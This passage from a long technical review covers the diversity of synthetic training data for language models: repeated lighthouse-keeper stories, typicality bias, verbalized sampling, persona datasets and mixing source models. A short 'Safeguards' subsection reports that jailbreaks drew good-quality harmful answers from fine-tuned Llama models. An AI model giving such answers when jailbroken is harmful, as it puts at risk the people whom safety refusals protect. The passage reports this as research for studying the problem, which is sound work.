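The 3.8% figure may also understate the amount of relevant evidence in the training data. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction, written for requests that specified the characters. A bare request leaves the characters open, so the model may rely mostly on the few examples that answered similarly open requests. If 2,000 of the stories answered open requests and half of those contained a core word, those 1,000 stories would be only 1.3% of the total but 50% of the relevant examples. Hamilton and Mimno did not calculate the rate for open requests, but they found that lighthouse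 stories were concentrated among generic fiction.

The higher rates in the later stages are also hard to interpret. The effect of preference tuning depends on how the chosen and rejected responses differ, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen responses. If the rejected responses mention lighthouses just as often, the data contains no preference for lighthouses. RL does not train the model to imitate the stories in its dataset.

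Generating stories with the versions of Olmo 3 released after each training stage would be a more direct test, because it would show when the lighthouses appear. Hamilton and Mimno sampled only a finished model. The stage with the highest rate of core words may not be the one that matters most, since Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think line lost most of its variety during SFT.

Hamilton and Mimno conjecture that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult material, which leaves inoffensive stories such as those about lighthouse keepers. They leave the question for future work. The conjecture fits their observation that the post-training data contains many stories about famous characters and much crude or sexual content, which Olmo 3 seldom produces. However, it doesn't explain why the models write about lighthouses when a story about a school or a farm would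 be just as safe.

The conjecture also does not explain how models from four developers came to share the pattern. IBM relays a possible explanation from Hamilton, who compared the pattern to a virus in an interview. In that account, the pattern began in a public collection of conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, later models learned it from those conversations, and developers then used those models to write new training data. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because the training data of Claude, Gemini and GPT is not public. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* describes Elias Thorne stories in self-published books, on YouTube and on fake news sites, where future web crawls could collect them.

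### How a preference for familiar text narrows output

A rival explanation is that raters prefer likely text, as described in the first section. This explanation doesn't require anything special about lighthouses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias and argue that preference tuning amplifies it from mild to strong. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have seen before and tend to believe statements that are easy to read.

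Zhang and colleagues model the score that a response y to a prompt x receives as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the real quality of the response, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a reference model, such as the base model, assigns to that response. α is the strength of the typicality bias, and ε is noise. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally good responses gets the higher score.

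Preference tuning usually maximises this score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. The best solution to this problem is known to be proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Substituting the biased score gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

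The bias therefore raises the reference probabilities to a power γ greater than one, which shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones. Suppose a reference model, asked for a story, writes about a lighthouse 50% of the time, a village 30% and a ship 20%, and all three stories are equally good. With γ = 3, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. With γ = 6, they become 95%, 4% and 0.4%. The narrowing is strongest where many answers are equally good, as in fiction, because no answer is favored for its quality.

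To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and the same correctness rating. The response to which a base model gave a higher probability also got the higher helpfulness rating more often than chance. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

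They also looked at four other preference datasets using five base models. The preferred response was the more likely one in 54% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the pairs were not matched for correctness, and good answers may be more predictable. GPT-4 rather than people labeled one of the datasets.

Even the HelpSteer result has limits, because two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and a base model may assign higher probability to clear writing. The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they use the average log probability per token while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. The data support the claim that a bias exists but don't show how much narrowing it causes.

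Typicality bias also cannot explain the name Elias by itself. Raising probabilities to a power only increases the lead of names that are already likely, and Elias is rare in web text and novels. Both accounts may be partly right. SFT on synthetic stories could have made Elias slightly more likely than other names, and preference tuning could then have greatly increased that lead. Nobody has tested this combination.

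*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) instead attributes the loss of diversity to the training method, arguing that the KL penalty gives too much weight to majority opinions. This can happen without typicality bias. Suppose raters prefer story A to story B 60% of the time. In the usual scoring model, A then scores higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model finds the two equally likely and the weight on the KL penalty, β, is 0.1, the tuned model will choose A about 98% of the time, even though raters preferred it only 60% of the time.

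The KL penalty combines two terms, one that keeps the tuned model close to the reference and one that rewards varied output. Slocum and colleagues weight the terms separately, so a developer can ask for more variety without changing how strongly the model is held to the reference. They report more diverse wording and meaning, and better accuracy on hard problems when the model gets many attempts. The two explanations are compatible, and Zhang and colleagues say that biased ratings worsen the problems with the training method. The two problems need different remedies, though, because a better training method would not remove a bias in the ratings.

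### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training, called verbalized sampling. A user asks for several responses and a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee, and can also ask for only unusual responses, for example those with a probability below 10%. They reason that a tuned model tends to give the most typical answer to any request, so a request for one joke gets the most typical joke. The most typical answer to a request for a distribution of jokes should itself be a varied set.

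In one of their examples, a model was asked several times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", and it wrote three openings in which a woman with the familiar name Elara disappears from her home. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses during a dance.

Verbalized sampling produced poems, stories and jokes that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. Diversity here is the mean pairwise distance between embeddings, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section, but human raters also found the outputs more diverse. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the rating for pairs of stories rose from 2.74 to 3.06, and for jokes from 1.83 to 3.01. Asking for a plain list of jokes already reached 2.93, so the probabilities added little. They added more for stories,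 where a plain list scored 2.76.

Verbalized sampling recovers only part of the diversity that training removes. Zhang and colleagues tested Tülu 3, another open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, on poems. The base model scored 45.4% for diversity. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after preference tuning, while verbalized sampling kept it at around 30% throughout. Because SFT lowered the score without using preference data, typicality bias in ratings can account for only part of the loss.

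Zhang and colleagues also tested the method for writing training data. They had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each prompting method, had a third model solve them, and trained three small models on the results. The small models' average accuracy was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% when the questions came from separate direct requests, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with lists that included probabilities. Asking for further batches in the same conversation raised it to 37.5%. These results are for mathematics and may not carry over to data that teaches a character.

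A paper from another group, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), found less benefit from the probabilities. Verbalized sampling performed about as well as a plain request for all the answers in one list, or slightly worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling covered 87.2%. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities (93.8% compared with 92.4%). Much of the benefit may therefore come from requesting many answers together.

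### What replaces the forbidden names

A developer could also forbid the overused words. Anthropic uses a list of forbidden names for some of Claude's training stories. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested this approach and several others with 20 models and 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given elements in a fixed order, so the prompts were less open than Hamilton and Mimno's. Elara and Elias were still among the five most common names in all four languages.

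Their main measure is the probability that two characters, drawn at random from a model's stories, have the same name:

SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here cᵢ is the number of characters with name i, and N is the total number of characters. If five of ten characters are called Elara and the rest all have different names, SR is 20/90, or 0.22. If a ban leads the model to call all five Hemlock instead, SR stays at 0.22. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts, one from names that were common before the intervention and one from all other names.

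Each model received a list of its own 20 most common names and an instruction not to use them. The part of the score from familiar names fell from 0.070 to 0.002, while the part from other names rose from about 0.002 to 0.014. The table compares the ban with two methods based on verbalized sampling, with results averaged across models.

| Method | Chance that two characters share a name | Characters with real first names, English stories |
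|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.3% | 52% |
| Ban on the 20 most common names | 1.6% | 20% |
| Five sets of names with probabilities | 0.8% | 43% |
| The same, rejecting overused names | 0.4% | 44% |

The ban lowered concentration by more than three-quarters. On average, only a small part of the repetition moved to new names, although Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe the effect as displacement. Some replacements were still very common in particular models. Google's Gemma 3 replaced Tiber with Hemlock and Fitzwilliam, Ministral 3 replaced Elias with Veyra, and Qwen 3.6 replaced Elara with Zog. Llama 3.3 had rarely named its characters, but when given the list of banned names, it produced 78 characters called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine in about 200 stories.

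Many of the replacement names are invented. The share of characters whose first name appears in an official register fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. A ban can therefore make text more varied but less natural. With a vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names, repetition rose slightly, though by no more than chance could explain.

The methods based on verbalized sampling have the model write a story with placeholders for the names and then propose five sets of names with probabilities. This reduced the chance of a shared name by 89%. Part of the reduction came from the placeholders, since choosing names in a separate step also reduced repetition without verbalized sampling. The strictest version keeps a running count of names and rejects any set containing one that has become too common, which brought the reduction to 95%. It uses about 3.3 times as many tokens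 as an ordinary request.

The running count matters when a developer generates a large dataset through separate requests. Elara remained the most common name throughout a run of 209 stories from one Qwen model without the count, at 9% to 12% of characters, but soon dropped from the top when the count was used. The count can also overcorrect, since its strictest version makes common names recur less often than they do in human fiction.

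Changing the names does not necessarily change the stories. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues removed the five required elements from the prompt, the stories became more alike, regardless of how the models chose character names. In a small blind test with three readers, one of them an author of the study, stories written with the strictest naming method had no significant advantage over ordinary ones in creativity or in how natural the names felt. A developer who bans the name Elias from a set of training stories may still get hundreds of stories about lonely lighthouse keepers with other names, unless the prompts also vary the setting and the plot.

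## Data written through many invented people or several source models

As a broader remedy than banning names, a developer can have one model write as thousands of invented people, or divide the writing among several models with different writing tendencies.

### From Persona Hub to Nemotron-Personas

Persona Hub, which Ge and colleagues released in 2024, brought the use of invented people in synthetic data to a large scale. It has a billion short descriptions of people, which a language model derived from web text. A developer picks one, such as a public relations manager who writes press releases for influencers, and asks a model for a question that this person might ask. Researchers call these descriptions personas too, but "profile" is a clearer word because they describe imagined users and authors, not the assistant that the developer is training.

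NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas keeps the method but chooses the people differently. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes the US edition. A statistical model of census tables and name frequencies first draws each person's basic attributes, such as age, sex, education and location, in realistic combinations. Another step adds personality traits. One call to a language model turns the attributes and traits into an outline, and a second call writes descriptions for particular contexts. When NVIDIA's researchers let a language model do the whole job, it failed to reproduce even the distribution of ages, so they use the statistical model to choose the population. The US edition has a million profiles and more than 560 occupations, and the collection now covers ten regions.

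This is density matching, but only for attributes that official statistics record. They don't record how often people lose their temper with an assistant, for example, so that frequency still depends on the language model. Later filtering can also spoil the match. Greco and colleagues warn that quality checks can remove difficult, rare or dialect-specific examples from a previously well-balanced dataset.

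Developers use the profiles widely. The Allen Institute for AI used them to write about 220,000 instruction examples for each SFT mixture of Olmo 3 Think. The Japanese company NTT DATA used them to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and its model's accuracy on a question-answering test rose from 15.3% to 79.3%. The gain reflects all of the new training, so it doesn't show how much the profiles contributed.

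### How much variety a profile adds

Persona Hub is appealing because of the claim that more authors mean more diverse text. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tested this claim in two ways. It first compared prompts written through Persona Hub profiles with two collections of prompts written by people. The synthetic prompts were less diverse on all five measures. For example, their compression ratios were 2.84 and 3.20, against 2.58 and 2.47 for the human prompts, and a higher ratio means more repetition. The comparison had no synthetic prompts written without profiles, so the profiles may have increased diversity, but not to the level of the human prompts.

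The second test isolates the effect of the profile. Two models answered 100 creative writing prompts with no profile, with a full one, or with only its first clause, so that the public relations manager above becomes "a PR manager". Kambhatla and colleagues assigned a different profile to each prompt, repeated this with 100 random pairings and averaged the results. They also tried telling the models to write no more words than the human author had, rounded up to the nearest ten. In the table, similarity is an embedding-based score of how alike the answers are, and lower numbers in every column mean more diversity.

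| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B, compression | Llama, similarity | DeepSeek-V3, compression | DeepSeek, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 2.77 | 0.57 | 2.36 | 0.58 |
| First clause | 2.71 | 0.58 | 2.30 | 0.58 |
| Full profile | 2.71 | 0.58 | 2.27 | 0.58 |
| Length limit only | 2.57 | 0.55 | 2.29 | 0.54 |
| Full profile and length limit | 2.51 | 0.55 | 2.20 | 0.55 |

The human answers scored 2.51 for compression and 0.53 for similarity. Profiles made the wording slightly less repetitive but did not make the answers less similar, and the full description worked hardly better than its first clause. A length limit reduced repetition in Llama's wording more than a profile did, and it was the only change that made either model's answers less similar. Profiles helped most with grammar. The compression ratio of DeepSeek's part-of-speech sequences fell from 5.50 to 4.90, about the human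 level of 4.91.

A profile seems to matter less when the prompt already determines most of the answer. The longer the prompt, the more closely DeepSeek's answer with a full profile resembled its answer with a short one. Profiles were also paired with prompts at random, so many of the invented people had nothing particular to add. The experiment did not cover Persona Hub's usual task, inventing a new request, where the profile has more room to influence the output.

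Profiles can also describe the reader. Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, had GPT-4o pick a suitable audience for each text from a few randomly chosen profiles. They then pretrained small models, with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on a mixture of real and synthetic text. Adding an audience to prompts that already varied in topic and style raised the measured diversity of the synthetic text and the models' average benchmark accuracy. The study did not directly compare invented readers with invented authors, though varying the reader might work better because it changes what a text has to explain. The benchmarks measured knowledge and reasoning, not character.

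### Searching for people a model would not invent

A model that invents people freely tends to produce agreeable, stereotypical ones. Paglieri and colleagues, whose case for coverage over density matching appeared in the first section, found that asking for diverse people did not solve this. They therefore searched for a program that generates profiles, using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best. The search works as follows:

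1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes 50 questionnaires. Each has a context, such as customers of food delivery apps, and usually two or three axes on which people differ, such as budget and diet. Ten questionnaires are set aside for the final test.
2. A candidate program receives the context and the axes. It decides where each of 25 people falls on each axis, and a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, expands these positions into full profiles.
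3. Gemma plays each person and answers the questionnaire on a five-point scale, with its memory wiped after every question. Averaging the answers for each axis turns the person into a point in a space of two or three dimensions.
4. Six metrics score how well the points fill the space.
5. Gemini sees some of the profiles and their scores, rewrites the program, and the cycle starts again.

The search ran for 500 rounds on ten separate populations of programs. It kept the best program for each metric in each population, so a program that was best on one metric could survive even if its average score was poor. The search took about 25 million calls to Gemma over three days, but the finished program can generate new profiles with little compute.

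Coverage, the first metric, estimates how much of the space lies near at least one person. Hull volume is the size of the smallest convex shape that contains every point, and dispersion is the radius of the largest empty region. The other metrics are the smallest distance between people, the average distance between people, and the KL divergence from an even spread of points. The table shows the main comparison's results on the ten test questionnaires for every metric except the smallest distance. Higher is better in the first three columns, and lower is better in the last two.

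| Source of the profiles | Coverage | Hull volume | Average distance | Dispersion | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best evolved program | 0.82 | 0.36 | 2.72 | 2.68 | 10.08 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 0.73 | 0.24 | 2.56 | 2.76 | 15.13 |
| Program written by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 2.41 | 2.85 | 11.86 |
| Standard simulation software | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.48 | 3.34 | 14.96 |
| A name and nothing else | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 3.61 | 24.71 |

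The evolved program scores best on every metric shown, although Claude's program had the lower KL divergence on the training questionnaires. The comparison with Nemotron-Personas is uneven because the evolved program is given the axes before it generates personas, whereas NVIDIA fixed its profiles long before anyone chose the axes. Random Nemotron profiles still came second on four of the five metrics, ahead of a program that a leading model had designed for diversity.

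A more demanding test compared 100 profiles from each source with 1,000 real people who had taken an online Big Five personality test. The evolved profiles covered 62.9% of the human range, Claude's covered 54.1% and Nemotron's 51.5%. The evolved profiles also matched the human frequencies best, with a KL divergence of 0.99 against 2.16 and 3.00. Here, aiming for coverage matched those frequencies better than sampling from a census did, perhaps because Gemma plays most people as agreeable unless their profile strongly suggests otherwise. Still, more than a third of the human range had no profile in it, and re-weighting the existing profiles cannot fill that gap. People who take personality tests online are also not a random sample of humanity.

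### Whether the outliers are caricatures

Any profile with extreme answers can raise a score for spread, even a caricature who strongly agrees with everything. Kambhatla and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models playing members of a social group gave flattened or stereotyped portrayals. Paglieri and colleagues checked for this by using three language models as judges, which rated 93.0% to 99.2% of the profiles realistic. They also report that 98% of the evolved profiles stayed within the range of the human personality scores. But a model can rate a stereotype as realistic if its own outputs contain the same stereotype, and plausible personality scores are weak evidence of how the person talks.

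They also looked at how the personas talked. In a scenario where a distracted driver had damaged their cars, personas from the other sources stayed polite and cooperative, while some of the evolved personas lost their temper. Anger is plausible after a crash, but no one compared the angry replies with what real drivers say.

In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe a month's work on HumanLM, a Stanford project that trains models to imitate users. To show what real people add, they compare model and human replies to a Reddit post that asks whether social media and politics are ruining people's lives. With a simple prompt, a model gave a balanced answer. With a more careful prompt, it took a side, but for much the same reasons each time. Real commenters mocked the question, wrote about their feelings, or explained how downvoting distorts what people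 see. One objected that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

Wu and Khatua then measured how predictable the replies were to Qwen3-8B, a model that had seen neither set. GPT-4o-mini's replies were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as Qwen3-8B's own, while the human replies were less predictable and far more spread out. Wu and Khatua also trained two user simulators with RL, rewarding each for resembling a reference reply. The reward rose steadily when the references were 10,000 synthetic replies but hardly moved with about as many human ones. The synthetic results alone would have suggested that the method worked.

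The curve may be flat partly because of the reward. If commenters react to a post in ten different ways, even an excellent simulator will seldom match the one reply it is scored against. The comparison also included no profiles designed to be unusual, and Wu and Khatua allow that a varied enough set of system prompts might help. Their results show that default synthetic users are too narrow, which is the problem Paglieri and colleagues set out to solve. It is still unclear whether the solution produces real outliers or caricatures. Testing this would require collecting statements from unusual people and seeing whether readers can tell them from invented statements.

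### Restyling the user in real conversations

In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) start from existing conversations, more than half of them real logs, and rewrite the user's messages in the voice of one of 743,010 profiles while keeping the request. A model that is given the profile then writes new replies, but the stored example contains only the conversation. The resulting dataset has 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages.

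Each profile describes a person's background and typing habits, with separate entries for capitals, punctuation, emoji, typos, abbreviations and sign-offs. Doan and colleagues pick occupations independently of region because too many of the Swiss people in their first attempts were watchmakers or software engineers.

They compared profile formats on 800 prompts, using a language model to judge whether each rewrite had adopted the person's style. The rewrites did so in 3.1% of cases with no profile, 5.5% with a Persona Hub description of about 13 words, and 69.2% with a PersonaFactory profile of about 280 words. This helps explain why Kambhatla and colleagues found so little benefit from detail, since their longer descriptions gave more information about a person's job but none about how the person writes. Adopting the style slightly reduced the share of rewrites that kept the user's intent,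 from 99.8% to 96.1%.

These rewrites show some caricature. Emoji appear more often in them than in real users' messages, and in a related test with profiles from other collections, greetings and slang were also several times too common. Doan and colleagues now recommend at most two such markers per message, but they generated the dataset without this limit. In a study with only 11 responses, human raters could barely tell rewrites from real messages, but a trained classifier could distinguish them. Rewriting made synthetic conversations more diverse in style and real ones somewhat less so, evidently because real users already wrote in more ways than the profiles describe.

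#### What happens when only the user changes

To test how the data affects a model, Doan and colleagues trained one base model, Apertus-v1.5-8B, on four versions of the same 79,817 conversations. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

| Version of the conversations | Instruction following | School mathematics | Median reply, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original user and replies | 67.9% | 70.1% | 1,131 |
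| Original user, new replies | 65.1% | 67.7% | 2,618 |
| Restyled user, original replies | 64.1% | 69.6% | 1,131 |
| Restyled user, new replies | 69.7% | 67.0% | 956 |

Restyling the user's messages while keeping the old replies lowered instruction following by 3.8 points (95% interval 0.9 to 6.7). One likely reason is that a rewrite can change the request as well as the style. By a strict count, about a quarter of the rewrites add, drop or alter part of the request, so the old reply no longer quite matches the new message. A model trained on such pairs could learn that the details of a request don't matter much. Doan and colleagues have not tested this explanation.

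The model trained on new replies to the restyled user scored 1.8 points higher than the model trained on the original data, a difference that may be chance, and 3.1 points lower in mathematics. When both models answered real users, two outside judge models chose the first model's answers in 55% to 58% of comparisons at equal length.

Training with untidy users did not also prepare the model for untidy prompts, though the argument for coverage would predict otherwise. Typing errors, missing punctuation and restyled test questions hurt all four models about equally.

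Training on the restyled data made the assistant match the user's style more closely. Doan and colleagues sent the models 300 requests, each worded in the voices of 12 different users. The correlation between the user's use of emoji and the assistant's was 0.39 after training on the restyled data and 0.13 after training on the original. The formality of the replies also followed the user's more closely, while the content of the replies was about equally stable with both datasets. These tests did not check whether the assistant also became more willing to agree with the user.

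Part of the dataset varies the assistant's manner directly, through 12 written styles such as compact expert prose or gentle reassurance. These styles can make the assistant less likely to follow instructions. When a conversation had a system prompt with a simple rule, such as a limit of 80 words, the assistant followed it 86% of the time without a style and 58% with one. Placing the system prompt last, as an explicit override, raised the rate with a style to only 66%.

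### Several source models

A model favours the same words and has the same blind spots however many people it plays. Using several source models addresses this more directly, and the idea draws heavily on research into what happens when a model is trained only on its own output.

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually get worse at predicting human text, in addition to losing variety as described in the first section. Sampling alone is enough to start this loss of variety. Suppose each new model perfectly copies the mix of kinds of text in 100 texts drawn from its predecessor. The chance that two random texts are of different kinds then falls by an average of 1% per generation, to 37% of its original value after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰). Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that year that the collapse does not occur if developers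 keep the real data and add synthetic text to it. Most developers do this, so the worst version of the problem is avoidable, but there may be little real data to keep for an assistant's character.

The proportion of synthetic text also matters when real data is kept. Chen and colleagues trained small models on 34 billion real tokens and increasing amounts of synthetic text. Accuracy generally improved up to 20 billion synthetic tokens and dropped sharply once synthetic tokens outnumbered real ones. The team had only 12.9 billion distinct synthetic tokens and repeated them to reach the larger amounts, which may account for some of the drop. Mixing the output of four source models raised diversity and accuracy slightly.

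In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) compared fine-tuning on answers from one model, several models, and humans. They had 12 models in three size groups write new answers to the requests in Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 requests with human answers. In each group, one dataset came entirely from a Llama 3.1 model and another from four models of different families, including Llama. They then fine-tuned the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on these datasets and on the human answers.

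The human answers were the most diverse. They scored 89.15 on a lexical scale based on Self-BLEU, where 100 would mean no overlap, and the synthetic answers scored 79.60. The averages for the three size groups all lie between 80 and 83, and the paper does not explain why the overall synthetic figure is lower. The semantic scores (mean pairwise distances) were 0.9713 for the human answers and 0.9507 for the synthetic ones. In the earlier illustration with equally common, unrelated groups, these scores would correspond to about 35 and 20 groups, though Schaffelder and Gatt call the gap in semantic scores modest. The models' answers were about three times as long as the human ones, which makes both comparisons less certain.

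#### Breadth of output

Schaffelder and Gatt's main measure of breadth is perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. They used the original Llama to score the output of each fine-tuned version, because they reasoned that a collapsed model would write only text to which the original assigned the highest probability. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model and a measure of how much it favours its own writing.

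| Fine-tuning data | Perplexity of output | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 0.258 |
| One source (Llama itself) | 1.26 | 0.193 |
| Four source models | 1.38 | 0.159 |
| People | 2.68 | −0.013 |

Training Llama on its own answers made it slightly more predictable, while training it on answers from four source models made it slightly less predictable. The four-source model also predicted human answers better than both the untuned model and the model trained on a single source. The benefit was small, as training on four sources raised perplexity by 0.08, compared with 1.38 for training on human answers.

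The effect may come from training on text that Llama would not have written, rather than from the number of sources. The single source was Llama itself, so adding other models also added such text. One result for the 70-billion-parameter model suggests that this text explains much of the effect. Training it only on answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave a perplexity of 1.27, and training it on answers from four models of its own size gave 1.26. A fairer test would include a dataset written entirely by another model, such as Qwen. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they cannot separate diversity of sources from other differences between the models, such as style and safety training.

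Other models' text was also more predictable than human text for the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama. Its median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers from other models in its size group and 7.04 on human answers. The models' generation settings suppressed unlikely words, which exaggerates the gap between synthetic and human text. But Wu and Khatua found a similar pattern, and this pattern limits what a developer can gain by adding more models.

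#### Safeguards

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Schaffelder and Gatt asked their models harmful questions, some combined with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards), and used the 70-billion-parameter Llama to rate each answer for harm and quality. Human data weakened the safeguards most clearly, but the harmful answers were often poor. Models trained on synthetic data gave higher-quality harmful answers, which could be more useful to someone with bad intentions.

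Mixing sources had no consistent effect on how often the models gave harmful answers. With jailbreaks, 39.4% of all answers from the 8-billion-parameter models were both harmful and of good quality. Of these, 36.3% came from the version trained on a single source, compared with the 25% expected if all four versions had been equally unsafe. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a single small source was again a problem, but with four sources the share of dangerous answers grew as the source models got larger. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that a model trained on data from several large models learns conflicting rules about what to refuse. This would fit the selection hypothesis, since a dataset written by four assistants contains four characters, and a jailbreak may bring out the most compliant one. Nobody has tested this by mixing sources that refuse the same things, and the ratings come from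 a single judge model from the same family as the models it rated.

#### Self-preference

Schaffelder and Gatt measured how much the fine-tuned Llamas favour their own writing as judges by having them compare summaries of 100 news articles. People and several models, including Llama, had written the summaries. The self-preference score is Llama's average rating of its own summaries minus its average rating of the others. All of the fine-tuning reduced this score. Data from four source models reduced it slightly more than data from one in every comparison, and human data reduced it most.

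After training on human data, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored near zero, but it chose every source's summaries about half the time, as a judge picking at random would. The training may therefore have removed its ability to tell good summaries from bad ones along with its bias. The 70-billion-parameter judge kept a strong preference for summaries by models over those by people, scoring 0.620 on that measure before fine-tuning, 0.608 after training on four source models of its own size, and 0.498 after training on human answers.

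## Off-topic personas and mixed styles in reasoning data

Unusual training data might change how a model reasons as well as how it sounds. Developers teach reasoning partly through SFT on traces, which are chains of thought usually written by a stronger model.

Reasoning data can vary in method, tone or persona. Two solutions to a geometry problem differ in method if one uses coordinates and the other uses similar triangles. They differ in tone if one is terse and the other chatty, and in persona if one is written as a cautious engineer and the other as an impulsive gambler. Nearly all the experiments below use problems with checkable answers, so they are weak evidence about reasoning over ethical choices.

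### Irrelevant people in mathematics problems

Huang and Guo (2025), in *Input-Time Scaling*, attached a short description of an invented person to each mathematics question and left the question, the trace and the answer unchanged. The model DeepSeek-R1 wrote three kinds of description:

- For a relevant persona, it saw the question and invented a person to suit it, such as a professor of probability who enjoys logic puzzles.
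- For an irrelevant persona, it invented someone who could not help, such as a jazz saxophonist who refuses to own a calculator.
- For a random persona, it started from one of 14 fields of knowledge. One of these includes mathematics, so some random personas may be relevant.

Huang and Guo did not filter the descriptions, so their relevance depends entirely on these instructions.

Huang and Guo trained eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and from a set of Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained on 800,000 examples. Each model learned from either LIMO, which has fewer than 1,000 carefully chosen problems and solutions, or 1,000 examples from OpenThoughts, a much larger collection whose answers nobody had checked. They call the OpenThoughts examples low-quality, although a strong reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote the traces.

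The main tests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult American school competition with 30 problems a year. Huang and Guo also added personas to the test questions, so training and testing each had four conditions, one without personas and one for each of the three kinds of persona. The table averages the AIME scores over both years and all three kinds.

| Model and training data | No personas | In testing only | In training only | In both |
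|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, OpenThoughts | 56.8% | 58.3% | 35.6% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, LIMO | 50.5% | 43.9% | 50.3% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek 32B, OpenThoughts | 48.3% | 48.9% | 75.0% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek 32B, LIMO | 80.0% | 65.6% | 71.1% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, OpenThoughts | 22.1% | 20.7% | 21.4% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B, OpenThoughts | 47.5% | 45.4% | 42.2% | 41.5% |

Huang and Guo conclude that a developer should add personas in both training and testing, and that their relevance hardly matters. The first row fits this advice, since the model solved about six more of the 60 problems with personas at both stages than it did without any. However, the same training lowered its score on ordinary questions by 21 points, so the model had come to depend on seeing a description in the prompt.

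The other rows fit less well. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did best on LIMO with no personas at all, and neither 7-billion-parameter model in the table benefited from them. Huang and Guo also say that irrelevant personas work better in training than relevant ones, but the results for the larger Qwen model are mixed. When personas were used at both stages, relevant ones in training gave that model its best average on OpenThoughts (68.9%) and its worst on LIMO (50.0%).

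The gain in the first row was limited to hard problems. On MATH-500, an easier test, that model scored 94.8% without personas and between 94.0% and 95.0% with them at both stages. By contrast, after training on OpenThoughts with personas, the smallest Qwen model solved 62% to 65% of the MATH-500 problems when they came without a persona and 2% to 7% when they came with one. It could evidently do much of the mathematics, so with a persona it may have failed to finish its answers or put them in the expected form.

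#### Other explanations for the gain

One possible explanation is regularisation, in which noise stops a model from memorising its training examples. Memorisation was a risk because the training schedule amounts to about 12 passes through 1,000 examples. But each question kept the same persona on every pass, so a model could memorise the two together. Regularisation should also improve performance on ordinary questions, yet performance on them fell sharply in the first row.

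Response length is another possible explanation for the improvement. With OpenThoughts, using personas in training shortened the larger Qwen model's responses by about 10% to 14%, and using them in testing shortened responses by about 47% to 61%. Huang and Guo interpret this as more efficient reasoning. But a model that gets stuck often keeps writing until it reaches the length limit, so the responses may be shorter because the model solved more problems.

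The test procedure makes this more likely. Huang and Guo gave the 32-billion-parameter models one attempt per problem and always took the most probable next token, which can leave a model stuck repeating itself. In their comparison, the DeepSeek model scores 56.7% and 40.0% on the two contests with this procedure, compared with 70.8% and 52.1% in results reported without it. Any change to the prompt that breaks a loop could raise the score and shorten the response.

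The strength of the starting model also explains much of the best result, 90% on AIME 2024 and 80% on AIME 2025. That result came from a vote among three versions of the larger DeepSeek model. The same model scored 87% and 73% after training on LIMO without personas.

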